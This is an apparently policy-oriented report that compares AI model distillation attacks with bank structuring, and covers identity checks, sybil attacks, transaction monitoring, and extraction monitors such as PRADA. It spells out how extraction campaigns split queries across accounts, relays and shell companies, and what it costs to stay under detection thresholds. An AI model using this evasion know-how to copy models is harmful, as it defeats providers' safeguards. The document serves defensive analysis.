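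The White House addressed extraction in memorandum NSTM-4, dated April 23, 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. It is a statement of policy and creates no offence.

A bill in Congress would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). According to LegisLetter, the bill defines a model extraction attack as querying a closed model to replicate it or train a competitor while getting around the owner's access controls. The government would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the networks that supply fraudulent accounts. It would then publish a list of attackers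 and decide whether to restrict American exports to them by adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets. Sanctioning foreign organisations in this way is quite different from making it a crime for any customer to split his queries.

The bill was apparently still pending in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. As of October, the Commerce Department had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the federal standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that NIST would first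 have to define a distillation attack.

### Should it be a crime?

Structuring law suggests the best argument for an offence. Prosecutors don't have to show where the woman's cash came from, only that she split it to evade the report. Under a similar law for queries, they wouldn't have to prove which model the answers had trained. Account bans alone also do little to discourage a laboratory that can buy replacement accounts within hours. Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from these campaigns and lose very little, and that only the government can impose penalties large enough to change this.

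But the $10,000 threshold is a public rule, made by a government that voters can remove. A provider sets its own limits and can change them overnight. If evading them were a crime, the provider could make lawful behaviour criminal by changing a limit. The Center for Data Innovation makes a related complaint that the House bill relies too heavily on terms of service. A broad offence might also cover a student who opens a second account for another free trial, or a researcher testing a model's safety. Structuring law has already led to seizures from innocent depositors. It is also somewhat awkward to protect AI companies' outputs this way while, as Johnson points out, writers and artists are suing those companies for training on their work without permission.

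*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on objections to the bill, describes a narrower test that would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This looks better than a copy of section 5324, because guilt would depend on deception rather than on where a company had set its limits. It would still do little about engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou, who are unlikely ever to appear in an American court. Its main targets would probably be account merchants and resellers in the United States and cooperating countries.

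### Which campaigns fit?

No known campaign matches structuring exactly, partly because the Chinese developers accused of copying Claude weren't entitled to use it at all. Google's case is impossible to classify without knowing how many accounts it involved. The others fall into four types.

| Type of campaign | Cases | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor divides its queries among coordinated accounts | DeepSeek, up to February 2026; perhaps the users OpenAI caught in July | Close | Avoiding detection was probably one of the aims |
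| One actor runs queries through a large or rotating supply of accounts | Alibaba, Xiaomi, Zhipu; Moonshot and MiniMax, up to February 2026 | Partial | The splitting resembles smurfing, but the accounts also got around regional bans or replaced banned accounts |
| A relay forwards real users' requests | Moonshot and DeepSeek, reported September 2026 | Poor | Nested correspondent accounts are a better match |
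| A developer buys or harvests other people's exchanges | SenseTime; MiniMax's shell company | Poor | The users wanted the answers for themselves, and nobody had to split anything |

The campaigns that most resemble structuring are also among the smallest. Together, their counted exchanges equal about 0.1 percent of Alibaba's total between May and July. For Alibaba, having spare accounts seems to have mattered more than keeping each account's traffic low.

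## Can identity checks stop one actor from holding many accounts?

Identity checks can make extra accounts scarcer and more expensive, but they can't stop a determined actor from holding many. A check can establish that an account belongs to a real person, but not that this person is the one using it.

### How a bank gets to know a customer

Before a US bank opens an account, it has to collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and an identification number. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a taxpayer number for Americans and allows a passport number or similar for foreigners. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify these details, and the customer may start using the account before it has done so. It may examine a passport or driver's licence, or compare the details with a credit bureau's records. It needs a "reasonable belief" that it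 knows who the customer is. If it can't form one, it must have procedures for when to refuse or close the account and when to file a SAR.

If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, the bank must identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent. If five people each own 20 percent, none of them meets that threshold, but the bank must still identify one person who runs the company. Banks used to have to repeat these checks whenever a company opened another account. In 2026 FinCEN dropped that requirement unless the bank has reason to doubt what it was first told.

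The bank also needs to understand what the account is for. A florist might expect to deposit $3,000 in cash a week, which gives the bank a baseline for judging later deposits. The bank rates the customer's risk based on factors such as the type of business, its location and the services it uses. There is no fixed schedule for updating this information. A bank normally does so when something happens, such as a change of ownership or an unexplained jump in activity.

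Most of this procedure helps a bank judge whether one customer's behaviour makes sense. For an actor with many accounts, the identification number and the beneficial owner matter most, because the bank can search for other accounts that share them. The rules don't limit the woman with $45,000 to one account, and banks are usually glad to open more, but if she opened five in her own name, her Social Security number would connect them immediately. Her five helpers each have a genuine number, however, and no identity check would reveal that they are working for her. The record of expected use might help a little if one of them is a student who said he would deposit $600 a month. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* warns banks that identifying customers does not fulfil their other duties, such as reporting suspicious activity.

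### Why somebody has to issue identities

Douceur's paper on sybil attacks explains why it is hard to stop one actor from holding many accounts without checking an official document. In his model, a participant can learn about a stranger from a trusted authority, from its own tests or from other participants. Its own tests are weak because an attacker with extra computing power, or with time between the tests, can pass for many participants.

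Relying on other participants has its own weaknesses. Suppose a system accepts any newcomer for whom *q* existing members vouch. Once an attacker controls *q* members, they can vouch for as many false identities as he likes. Even an attacker who can afford only one identity at a time can do well if the honest members test newcomers at different times. He divides the members into groups of *q* and gives each group a different name, reusing the same computer for every test. With *C* honest members, the number of identities he gets is

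$$g = \left\lfloor \frac{C}{q} \right\rfloor$$

If there are 1,000 honest members and the system requires ten vouchers, he can obtain 100 identities.

Douceur chose assumptions that favour the defenders, such as that every message arrives and nobody can jam the network. Even so, a defence without an authority could work only if everyone had nearly equal resources, all the tests took place at once and the system required more participants to vouch for an identity than there were attackers. He argues that no large system can meet these conditions.

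Some of the cheaper checks that an AI provider might use have similar weaknesses. A small sign-up fee tests resources, so a laboratory with a thousand times a student's budget can pass for a thousand students. A phone number that can be reused a week later can verify many accounts, just as one computer can pass for many by taking Douceur's tests one after another. With a university e-mail address, the university vouches for the holder, so the check is only as reliable as the university's control over who gets an address.

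That leaves the trusted authority, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each entity exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way to ensure this. Governments come fairly close for people, but not for companies. An American normally has one Social Security number for life, although someone with two nationalities may have two passports. One person can, however, register as many companies as he is willing to pay for.

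KYC therefore relies on a good authority for verifying the identity of people and a poor one for companies. A government can certify that a thousand customers are different people, but the provider also needs to know whether they are all working for the same laboratory.

### Mules, invented people and borrowed faces

Criminals use mule accounts to exploit this gap. In an operation between September and November 2021, Europol and police forces in 27 countries identified 18,351 money mules and made 1,803 arrests. Many of the mules would have passed a properly run identity check because they used their real identities.

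A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine Social Security number with a made-up name. In February 2013, federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged 18 people over a scheme that had used more than 7,000 false identities to obtain tens of thousands of credit cards, with confirmed losses of more than $200 million. The largest extraction campaigns used about as many accounts as this ring had cards. The ring also had a harder job than someone copying a model would, because it had to build a credit history for each invented person before lenders would lend them much.

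Forging a document has become cheaper. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, a website that sold realistic pictures of fake identity documents for $15. Its reporter used one to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. That November, FinCEN warned banks of a rise in suspicious activity reports describing deepfakes, which are images, video or audio generated or altered by AI to seem real. Many of the reports involved false identity documents.

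Asking for a live picture of the customer's face helps, but criminals have beaten that too. In a case that Hong Kong police described in 2023, a group used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. On at least 20 occasions it used deepfakes to imitate the people on the cards. If each bank had strictly allowed only one account per card, the group could have opened at most eight accounts at any one bank, even if every deepfake had worked.

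These cases prove that people can defeat the checks. They don't show how often this happens, because a bank can count only the mules it catches.

### Companies with no visible owner

A shell company exists legally but does little or no real business. Specialised firms will form one for a fee, and international standards require them to identify its real owner. *Global Shell Games*, a 2014 book by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes their experiment testing whether these firms comply.

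The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and sent more than 7,400 e-mails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They randomly assigned different versions of the e-mail so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the basic version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. In others, his background suggested corruption or terrorist financing, he mentioned the international rules, or he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

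Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, even when the e-mail mentioned penalties, and offering them more money made them less careful. Fairly obvious signs of crime often made little difference to how they responded.

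The researchers did not form the companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport later. The results are still a problem for anyone who relies on company records, because a buyer needs only one careless firm. If 22 percent of replies contain no request for documents, and the replies are independent, a buyer who receives ten replies has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one without a request.

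The United States tried to deal with this through the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN narrowed the requirement to foreign companies registered to do business in the country. A rule issued in August 2026 made the change permanent (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026). FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already reported (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The Treasury says the reports burden millions of law-abiding owners and that ending them will not harm national security.

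A company formed in Delaware no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it, even if the owner lives in Hangzhou, because the reporting rule treats it as American. Its bank must still ask who the owner is. AI providers never had access to FinCEN's database, so the change doesn't affect their own checks, but an investigator following up a provider's tip has one less source for identifying the owner.

A provider may face a shell company like MiniMax's, which resells American models. Anthropic says the company has no obvious links to MiniMax and does not disclose who owns it. Checking the company's registration would probably confirm only that it exists.

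### What model providers ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using its API. Organisations that passed gained access to more advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could have verified about four a year. The rule was stricter by August 2026, when OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* allowed each individual to verify only one account or organisation and warned that further attempts might lead to a block.

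OpenAI's identity check requires a customer to photograph a physical government document and may also require a selfie. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots and digital licences, which should stop some of the cruder forgeries. It may ask a business for its legal name, address, registration number and official documents, and compare them with government records. But customers who aren't approved keep their existing access, so the check controls who can use particular models and features more than how many accounts someone can open.

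Anthropic began asking for identification in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that month that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists much the same documents as OpenAI does. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds them. Customers may have to verify themselves to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. Anthropic's systems can also trigger a check on an account that appears to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans the account if it fails the check.

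Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest customers the trouble, but it depends on noticing those accounts first. Alibaba's campaign was running by April 22, the same month Anthropic introduced its checks, and grew much larger afterwards. Presumably few of the campaign's accounts had to pass an identity check. The campaign is therefore poor evidence about what universal checks would achieve, but it suggests that checking only some customers leaves room for thousands of false accounts.

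Neither company mentions beneficial owners in its list of requirements, although OpenAI says its review may include "compliance or risk screening". Checks at sign-up also can't prevent the use of stolen API keys, because a stolen key belongs to a genuine customer who may have passed every check.

For sensitive abilities, providers can go further and admit only customers they have vetted. Anthropic came to favour this for biology after it found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins. Their stated aim was largely medical, but the same work could help somebody make a weapon, and a classifier reading the requests couldn't reliably tell which they intended. Anthropic concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI also requires separate approval for some models.

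Restricting access may also protect a model from copying. As of September, Anthropic had seen no extraction attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public, although its public models were under constant attack. A provider can investigate a small number of customers quite thoroughly, but it could hardly do the same for every user of a public model. It would lose most of its revenue if it sold only to customers it had investigated.

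### Identity checks for rented computers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks at a different point, when a developer rents computers to train a model. American export rules restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet, and cloud companies had no duty to verify its identity. Egan and Heim argued against banning such rentals because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't take back an exported chip. Cloud companies also already measure each customer's use for billing.

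Their scheme would apply the checks above a threshold, set as a total number of calculations and revised as training methods improve. Cloud companies would have to identify customers above it, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme with help from the industry.

A developer could evade such a threshold through structuring, by dividing the work among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate with one another and the government to prevent this. But a training run is harder to split than cash, because the chips normally have to exchange large amounts of data while they work.

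The scheme would do little about extraction. It covers the training of models but not their use to answer queries, which is all a copier needs from the provider. It could apply later, when he trains his student model, but only if he rents computers from a company the scheme covers. Even then, he might stay below the threshold without trying, because training an existing model on a few million extracted answers takes far less computing than building a leading model from scratch.

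The Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. According to BIS, the department's export-control bureau, it would require American cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The checks were for foreign customers, but a company would presumably have to ask all its customers where they were from to identify the foreign ones. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes a further duty to report transactions that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. A company could not avoid this duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such a transaction.

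Neither plan appears to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. There is no sign that the department has since issued a final version, and Egan and Heim's broader scheme also remains a proposal. Even a final rule would probably not have covered an ordinary model API, because the proposal concerned computing infrastructure on which customers run their own software.

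### When does a check cost enough to matter?

If no identity check can exclude every false account, much of a check's value lies in making false accounts more expensive. If an account costs *c* dollars and yields *n* exchanges before the provider bans it, it adds *c*/*n* dollars to the cost of each exchange.

As an illustration, an account that costs $2 and yields 2,000 exchanges adds $0.001 to the cost of each exchange. If the provider bans the account after 50 exchanges, it adds $0.04. A copier who wants a million exchanges would spend $1,000 on 500 accounts in the first case and $40,000 on 20,000 in the second. If the tokens for each answer cost two cents, as in the earlier example, the accounts would add 5 percent to the copier's bill in the first case and triple it in the second.

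A stricter check could raise the price of an account to, say, $50 or $500, because the copier would have to pay someone to lend a real identity or invent a fake one. The table shows how much the price of the account adds to the cost of each exchange. The middle column assumes about 1,150 exchanges per account, the average in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba.

| Price of an account (illustrative) | Banned after 50 exchanges | Banned after 1,150 | Banned after 2,000 |
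|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.04 | $0.002 | $0.001 |
| $50 | $1.00 | $0.04 | $0.025 |
| $500 | $10.00 | $0.43 | $0.25 |

A large company could afford these costs. At $500 each, the almost 25,000 accounts in the June letter would have cost Alibaba about $12.5 million. In 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, more than $50 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The accounts would have cost about 0.025 percent of that.

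Being able to afford the accounts doesn't make them worth buying, though. A laboratory should stop when an extracted answer costs more than an equally useful one from another source, such as a programmer or its own model. If the alternative costs *v* dollars and the tokens cost *p*, extraction stops being worthwhile when

$$c > n(v - p)$$

Suppose *v* is 50 cents and *p* is two cents. If each account lasts for 2,000 exchanges, the laboratory gives up only when an account costs more than $960. If each lasts for only 50, it gives up when an account costs more than $24. A check that raised the price to $50 would therefore be a nuisance in the first case but could end the campaign in the second. The 50-cent value is a guess, and a correct solution to a hard programming problem might be worth far more. A laboratory facing higher prices would probably drop its least useful queries first and keep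 paying for the most useful ones.

The supply of identities might matter more than the price of accounts. If a provider enforced a limit of one account per person on everyone, 25,000 accounts would require 25,000 willing people, stolen identities or convincing fake ones. Each person recruited might also talk to the police. Nobody has published evidence of how quickly account merchants could find that many people or identities.

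Identity checks would probably hurt small resellers more. If a new account comes with $5 of free use and a reseller wants only that free use, a check that costs $10 to get past makes the account worthless to him, even if the provider is slow to ban it. Such accounts are one reason resold access is so cheap, so laboratories that buy from the same resellers would also have to pay more.

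## How do banks monitor transactions for splitting, and where has it failed?

When identity checks don't reveal that several depositors are working for one person, a bank still has records of their transactions. Its software adds up each day's cash to see whether the bank must file a CTR, and looks for suspicious patterns over longer periods. This catches some people who split their cash, especially those who use only one account. But in two of the costliest failures on record, at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and TD Bank, criminals had little need to split their cash.

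### Which deposits count as one?

The aggregation rule determines which cash transactions a bank adds together before it compares the total with $10,000. This depends on whose cash it is, which isn't always obvious. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012) considers a married couple who have a joint account and can also sign for a business account. On one day the wife deposits $4,000 in the joint account and the husband deposits $7,000 in the business account. The deposits total $11,000, but the bank doesn't file a CTR because different people made them and, if the business is a separate legal entity, made them on behalf of different parties.

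It is harder for a bank to decide whether to combine transactions when they come from different companies with the same owner. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Owner* (2012) builds on an earlier ruling about a person who owned three companies, each with its own tax number and account, and regularly used one company's money to pay the others' expenses. A bank can normally treat separately incorporated companies as separate, but not if the owner runs them as one business. Shared staff and premises are also signs that the owner is doing so.

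The rule applies only if the bank has "knowledge" that the transactions belong together, but doesn't define the word. The casino version, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, is more explicit and treats a casino as knowing whatever its employees know in the course of their work, including what they learn by examining its records and logs.

Under the eCFR text, banks also total cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day doesn't trigger a CTR.

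### From five deposits to an alert

The woman who deposits $9,000 a day from Monday to Friday never exceeds the daily reporting threshold, so the bank has to rely on transaction monitoring. Banks keep their exact rules secret, but the common types are well known. Suppose she earns $3,000 a month as a receptionist and told the bank that she would rarely deposit cash.

One type of rule adds up cash over several days. If *x*ᵢ is the cash she deposits on day *i*, her total for the *w* days ending on day *t* is

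$$S_w(t) = \sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} x_i$$

The software raises an alert when this total exceeds the window's limit. If the limit were $20,000 over five days, her total of $18,000 on Tuesday would not trigger an alert, but her total of $27,000 on Wednesday would. If she deposited $9,000 every Monday instead, her five-day total would never exceed $9,000, but a limit of $30,000 over 30 days would trigger an alert on the fourth Monday. Banks therefore use several windows at once.

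Another type of rule counts deposits slightly below the reporting threshold. If three deposits between $8,000 and $10,000 in a month trigger an alert, the receptionist triggers this rule on Wednesday too. A restaurant that takes in $9,000 a day would also trigger it, so banks compare activity with what they expect of the customer. The restaurant's deposits match its business, but the receptionist's first deposit is three times her monthly salary, so this comparison could raise an alert on Monday.

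The comparison is less reliable when the bank's information is out of date. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) note in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, a review of monitoring methods, that banks have rarely updated the details they collect when a customer opens an account, so a risk rating can stay the same for years. They also criticise fixed limits, which launderers learn to stay under. Adjusting the limits may not help much. In one study they describe, tuning a bank's rules cut alerts by only 5.4 percent without missing more suspicious activity.

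### From an alert to a report

When a transaction triggers an alert, an analyst checks the customer's history and closes the alert if there is an innocent explanation, such as the sale of a car. Otherwise the analyst passes the case to an investigator, who can look at the customer's other accounts, speak to the branch and ask the customer where the cash came from.

Suppose the receptionist says she sold her late father's coin collection but has no receipt, and a teller remembers her asking on Monday how much she could deposit without paperwork. The bank has reason to suspect she was trying to evade a CTR. Her deposits total more than $5,000, so the bank must file a SAR, even if the story about the coins is true. It doesn't have to close her account.

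If the teller remembered nothing and she produced a receipt, the bank would probably drop the case. Under the October 2025 guidance from FinCEN and the bank regulators, it doesn't have to document a decision not to file a SAR. If it does file one, it doesn't have to review the customer again to see whether the activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and banks and others came to treat this as a requirement. A bank that keeps to the old schedule would normally file its second report 150 days after first detecting the activity.

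The guidance is meant to save work on honest businesses. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, Under Secretary Hurley of the Treasury called the time and expense of reporting structuring data on them inefficient and unnecessary. Banks must still design their programmes to detect structuring, with monitoring settings that suit their risks. But an investigator who finds a helper's deposit harmless may not record why, and a colleague who later looks into another of the five helpers would have less information.

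### The published threshold and the secret settings

Because the reporting threshold is public, people who want to avoid a CTR choose sums slightly below $10,000, which gives the bank a pattern to look for. The alert settings are secret, so the receptionist may guess that repeated deposits of $9,000 look suspicious, but she doesn't know how many are too many, or over how long. She has to make deposits more slowly than she may need to, find more helpers or risk setting off an alert. But secrecy also keeps customers from checking whether the settings are fair, and a dishonest employee can reveal them.

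The number of transactions needed to avoid a report depends on the public reporting threshold. Someone with $45,000 needs at least five transactions to keep each one at or below $10,000. According to Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, FinCEN now requires some money services businesses (a category that includes cheque cashers and money transmitters) in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions from $1,000. At those businesses, the same person would need at least 46 transactions to keep each one below $1,000.

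The threshold for banks may soon rise. In January 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The bill would also raise some SAR minimums, including one from $5,000 to $10,000. It had reached the full House by March (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 1799*, 2026). With a $30,000 threshold, the receptionist would need only two deposits.

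The Treasury is considering its own increase. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to take into account how long a bank has known the customer. This would spare many established businesses some paperwork but also make old accounts more valuable to anyone looking for a money mule.

### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

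In 2012 Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, began installing "intelligent deposit machines", which count banknotes and credit the money to an account immediately. According to ifa's *Commonwealth Bank to pay $700m AUSTRAC penalty* (2018), a machine accepted up to 200 notes, or as much as A$20,000, at a time. That is twice the amount at which Australian banks must file a threshold transaction report, their equivalent of a CTR.

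Commonwealth Bank of Australia's software was supposed to file these reports automatically, but the bank had introduced a new transaction code for some machine deposits without setting the software to look for it. In *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AMLCTF proceedings* (2018), the bank admitted filing 53,506 reports late. ZDNet's *Commonwealth Bank and Austrac reach AU$700m agreement over anti-money laundering breaches* dates the failure from November 2012 to September 2015.

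The unreported deposits came to about A$625 million and averaged roughly A$11,700. These depositors had not kept below the threshold. According to Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case*, the bank filed most of the reports only after AUSTRAC, the Australian regulator that receives them, pointed out that they were missing.

AUSTRAC also alleged that for three years the bank did not follow its own monitoring programme on 778,370 accounts. It said the bank took no steps to assess the machines' money-laundering risk until mid-2015, three years after introducing them. It also said that even when the bank suspected structuring, it did not monitor the customers to manage the risk.

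In June 2018 Justice Yates of the Federal Court ordered the bank to pay A$700 million. According to Banking Day, A$125 million of this was for the late reports, or about A$2,300 per report, and A$100 million was for the unmonitored accounts.

The reports were late because the bank's software didn't check the deposits they covered. Comparing each deposit with A$10,000 is a simple test, and it would have worked if the software had applied it to them. The bank could have found the gap by comparing the number of large cash deposits in its ledger with the number of reports it had filed. Its incentives probably contributed. An inquiry for Australia's banking regulator concluded in 2018 that the bank's financial success had made it complacent about other risks. But the failure to act on suspected structuring is harder to blame on software, since the bank already had the information it needed.

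### TD Bank's unmonitored trillions

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act. The Justice Department said the bank did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The bank excluded most cheques and all domestic ACH payments, the electronic transfers that Americans commonly use for wages and bills. It added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022, although it introduced new services in that period.

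Da Ying Sze moved more than $470 million through the bank, much of it by depositing cash in accounts held in other people's names. He gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. His deposits were often so large that the bank had to file currency transaction reports. More than 500 of these reports, covering over $400 million, failed to identify him as the person making the transaction, so an investigator searching for his name would have missed them.

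Better pattern detection would probably have made little difference, because employees could see what was happening. One employee asked how Sze's activity was not money laundering, and a colleague replied that it "100% is".

Prosecutors put much of the blame on TD Bank's incentives. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. Monitoring coverage also fell short, partly because the bank was unwilling to pay for it. TD agreed to pay about $3 billion to several agencies, and its main federal regulator capped the size of its American retail business.

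A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would have examiners consider separately whether a bank had set up a sound programme and whether it had put that programme into practice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Commonwealth Bank mostly failed to carry out its own programme, while TD's programme excluded most of its business from the start. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Regulations with Bank Regulators Making Coordinated Proposals* describes a test for "significant or systemic" failures to maintain a programme. Both banks would presumably still fail this test, but a bank that missed the receptionist because of a reasonable setting would have less to fear. The rule was still a proposal in July and would take effect a year after FinCEN issued a final version.

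### How would this work for queries?

An AI provider can adapt most of these rules, starting with aggregation. The competitor with 500 accounts sends only 20 queries a day from each, far below the 1,000 that prompt a review. If the provider adds up the queries from all the accounts it links to one person, it needs to link only 51 of the 500 to pass that threshold.

The provider has to decide what evidence is enough to treat accounts as one. The casino rule seems a better starting point than the bank rule because the provider's most useful information is in its logs. FinCEN's guidance on common owners is also useful because it covers how the companies are run as well as who owns them. A shared payment card alone could mislead, because a university might pay for 300 researchers who have never met.

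Counting queries over several time windows would help against accounts that last. Suppose a provider that flags accounts for exceeding 1,000 queries a day adds a limit of 6,000 over 30 days. The most an account could send in 30 days without being flagged would fall from 30,000 to 6,000, so a competitor who wants a million answers in that time would need at least 167 accounts instead of 34. A programmer who sends 900 queries on each of three days and few on the others would stay under both limits. Cutting the daily limit to 200 would restrict the competitor just as much but would flag the programmer three times. The 30-day limit would not further restrict accounts that last only two days, so the provider also needs to watch what new accounts do.

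Keeping alert settings secret probably works less well for a provider than for a bank. The receptionist has one account and may never learn why the bank flagged her, but somebody with thousands of accounts can compare the banned ones with the rest. The provider could make this harder by varying its settings between accounts, or by waiting and banning a group at once, although waiting lets the accounts collect more answers.

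Expected use may be the hardest part for model providers to copy, because many people start using a model without telling the provider what they want it for. A provider could ask business customers how much they expect to use the model and for what, then compare their traffic with the answer. If a company says it runs a help desk for dentists in Ohio, its traffic should be highest during those dentists' working hours. For individuals, the provider could compare each account with the typical activity of accounts of the same age on the same plan. But a relay's traffic comes from real people doing ordinary work, so each of its accounts might look normal.

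None of this helps if the monitoring misses part of the traffic, as it did at both banks. Customers can reach a model through the provider's API, its consumer apps, free trials, cloud companies and other firms' products, such as the Kiro coding tool. A provider can compare the number of queries its servers answered with the number its monitoring software examined, much as Commonwealth Bank could have compared deposits with reports. A large difference would mean the software had missed a route. If another company sells the access, the provider may also need that company's records to tell the users apart.

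### The agencies' warning signs

The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that AI companies watch for usage out of proportion to the subscription, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", meaning as much traffic as a large business would send. CyberInsider lists other signs from the advisory, including activity around the clock and accounts shared across several internet addresses. Most of these warning signs have a close equivalent in banking.

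| Warning sign | Similar sign at a bank | Honest customer who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage out of proportion to the subscription | Activity that doesn't fit the customer's income or business | A programmer who gets full value from a flat-rate plan |
| Maximum usage from a new account | Large deposits soon after an account opens | A company moving its software from another provider |
| Enterprise-scale throughput on a consumer plan | Business-sized cash deposits in a personal account | A founder who hasn't yet bought a business plan |
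| Activity around the clock | Cash deposits when the customer's business is closed | Anyone running an automated task overnight |
| One account used from many internet addresses | A funnel account that receives cash in many cities | An employee who travels |
| Coordinated behaviour across accounts | Deposits by several people for one person | A class doing the same homework |

The subscription sign is the easiest to measure. A provider can price an account's token use at API rates and divide by what the customer paid. If a $100 monthly subscription consumes tokens that would have cost $3,000 through the API, the ratio is 30. The agencies say Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, and a high ratio makes this worthwhile. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports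 that the agencies' advisory singles out StepFun for spreading its sessions across a pool of employee accounts. Spreading sessions this way would tend to even out the ratios, so the provider might see many moderately heavy users instead of a few extreme ones.

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that large companies' legitimate work can produce some of the same signs, so volume alone doesn't prove abuse. FinCEN tells banks much the same about deposits near $10,000.

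The volume signs would probably have worked best against Zhipu, and against Alibaba at its peak, when the average account sent hundreds of queries a day. They would have been much weaker against Moonshot's relay, where the average account sent about six. A provider could recognize the relay's 30,000 daily requests as enterprise-scale traffic only after it had linked the accounts.

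## What can a provider detect from the queries alone?

A provider can sometimes recognise an extraction campaign from its accounts' queries, even when no single account stands out. This works best when the copier wants something ordinary customers rarely ask for and his accounts make up a large share of those the provider is examining. Banks have no comparable evidence, because one banknote looks much like another, whereas a query shows at least part of what the customer wants.

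### From one account to several

Early monitors judged each customer separately. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a monitor for models that classify images, such as photographs of road signs. Copiers at the time sent artificially altered pictures, which they spaced out to learn as much as possible from each answer. The monitor measured the distance between each new picture and the most similar one the customer had already sent. An ordinary customer's distances roughly formed a bell curve, while a copier's bunched around a few values. With the right settings, the monitor caught all four attacks that Juuti and colleagues tried, with few or no false alarms. A copier could hide by adding dummy pictures, but needed three to ten for every useful one.

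The monitor can assess a customer only after at least 100 queries, which is more than the average account in Moonshot's relay sent in ten days.

In *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) had already considered customers who work together. They studied decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of questions about the input. Their monitor estimated how much of the tree a group of customers could reconstruct by pooling the answers they received. In one test, ten customers sent 1,000 queries each. The monitor estimated that the best-informed customer could reconstruct 28 percent of the tree, the best-informed three together 51 percent, and the best-informed five together 69 percent.

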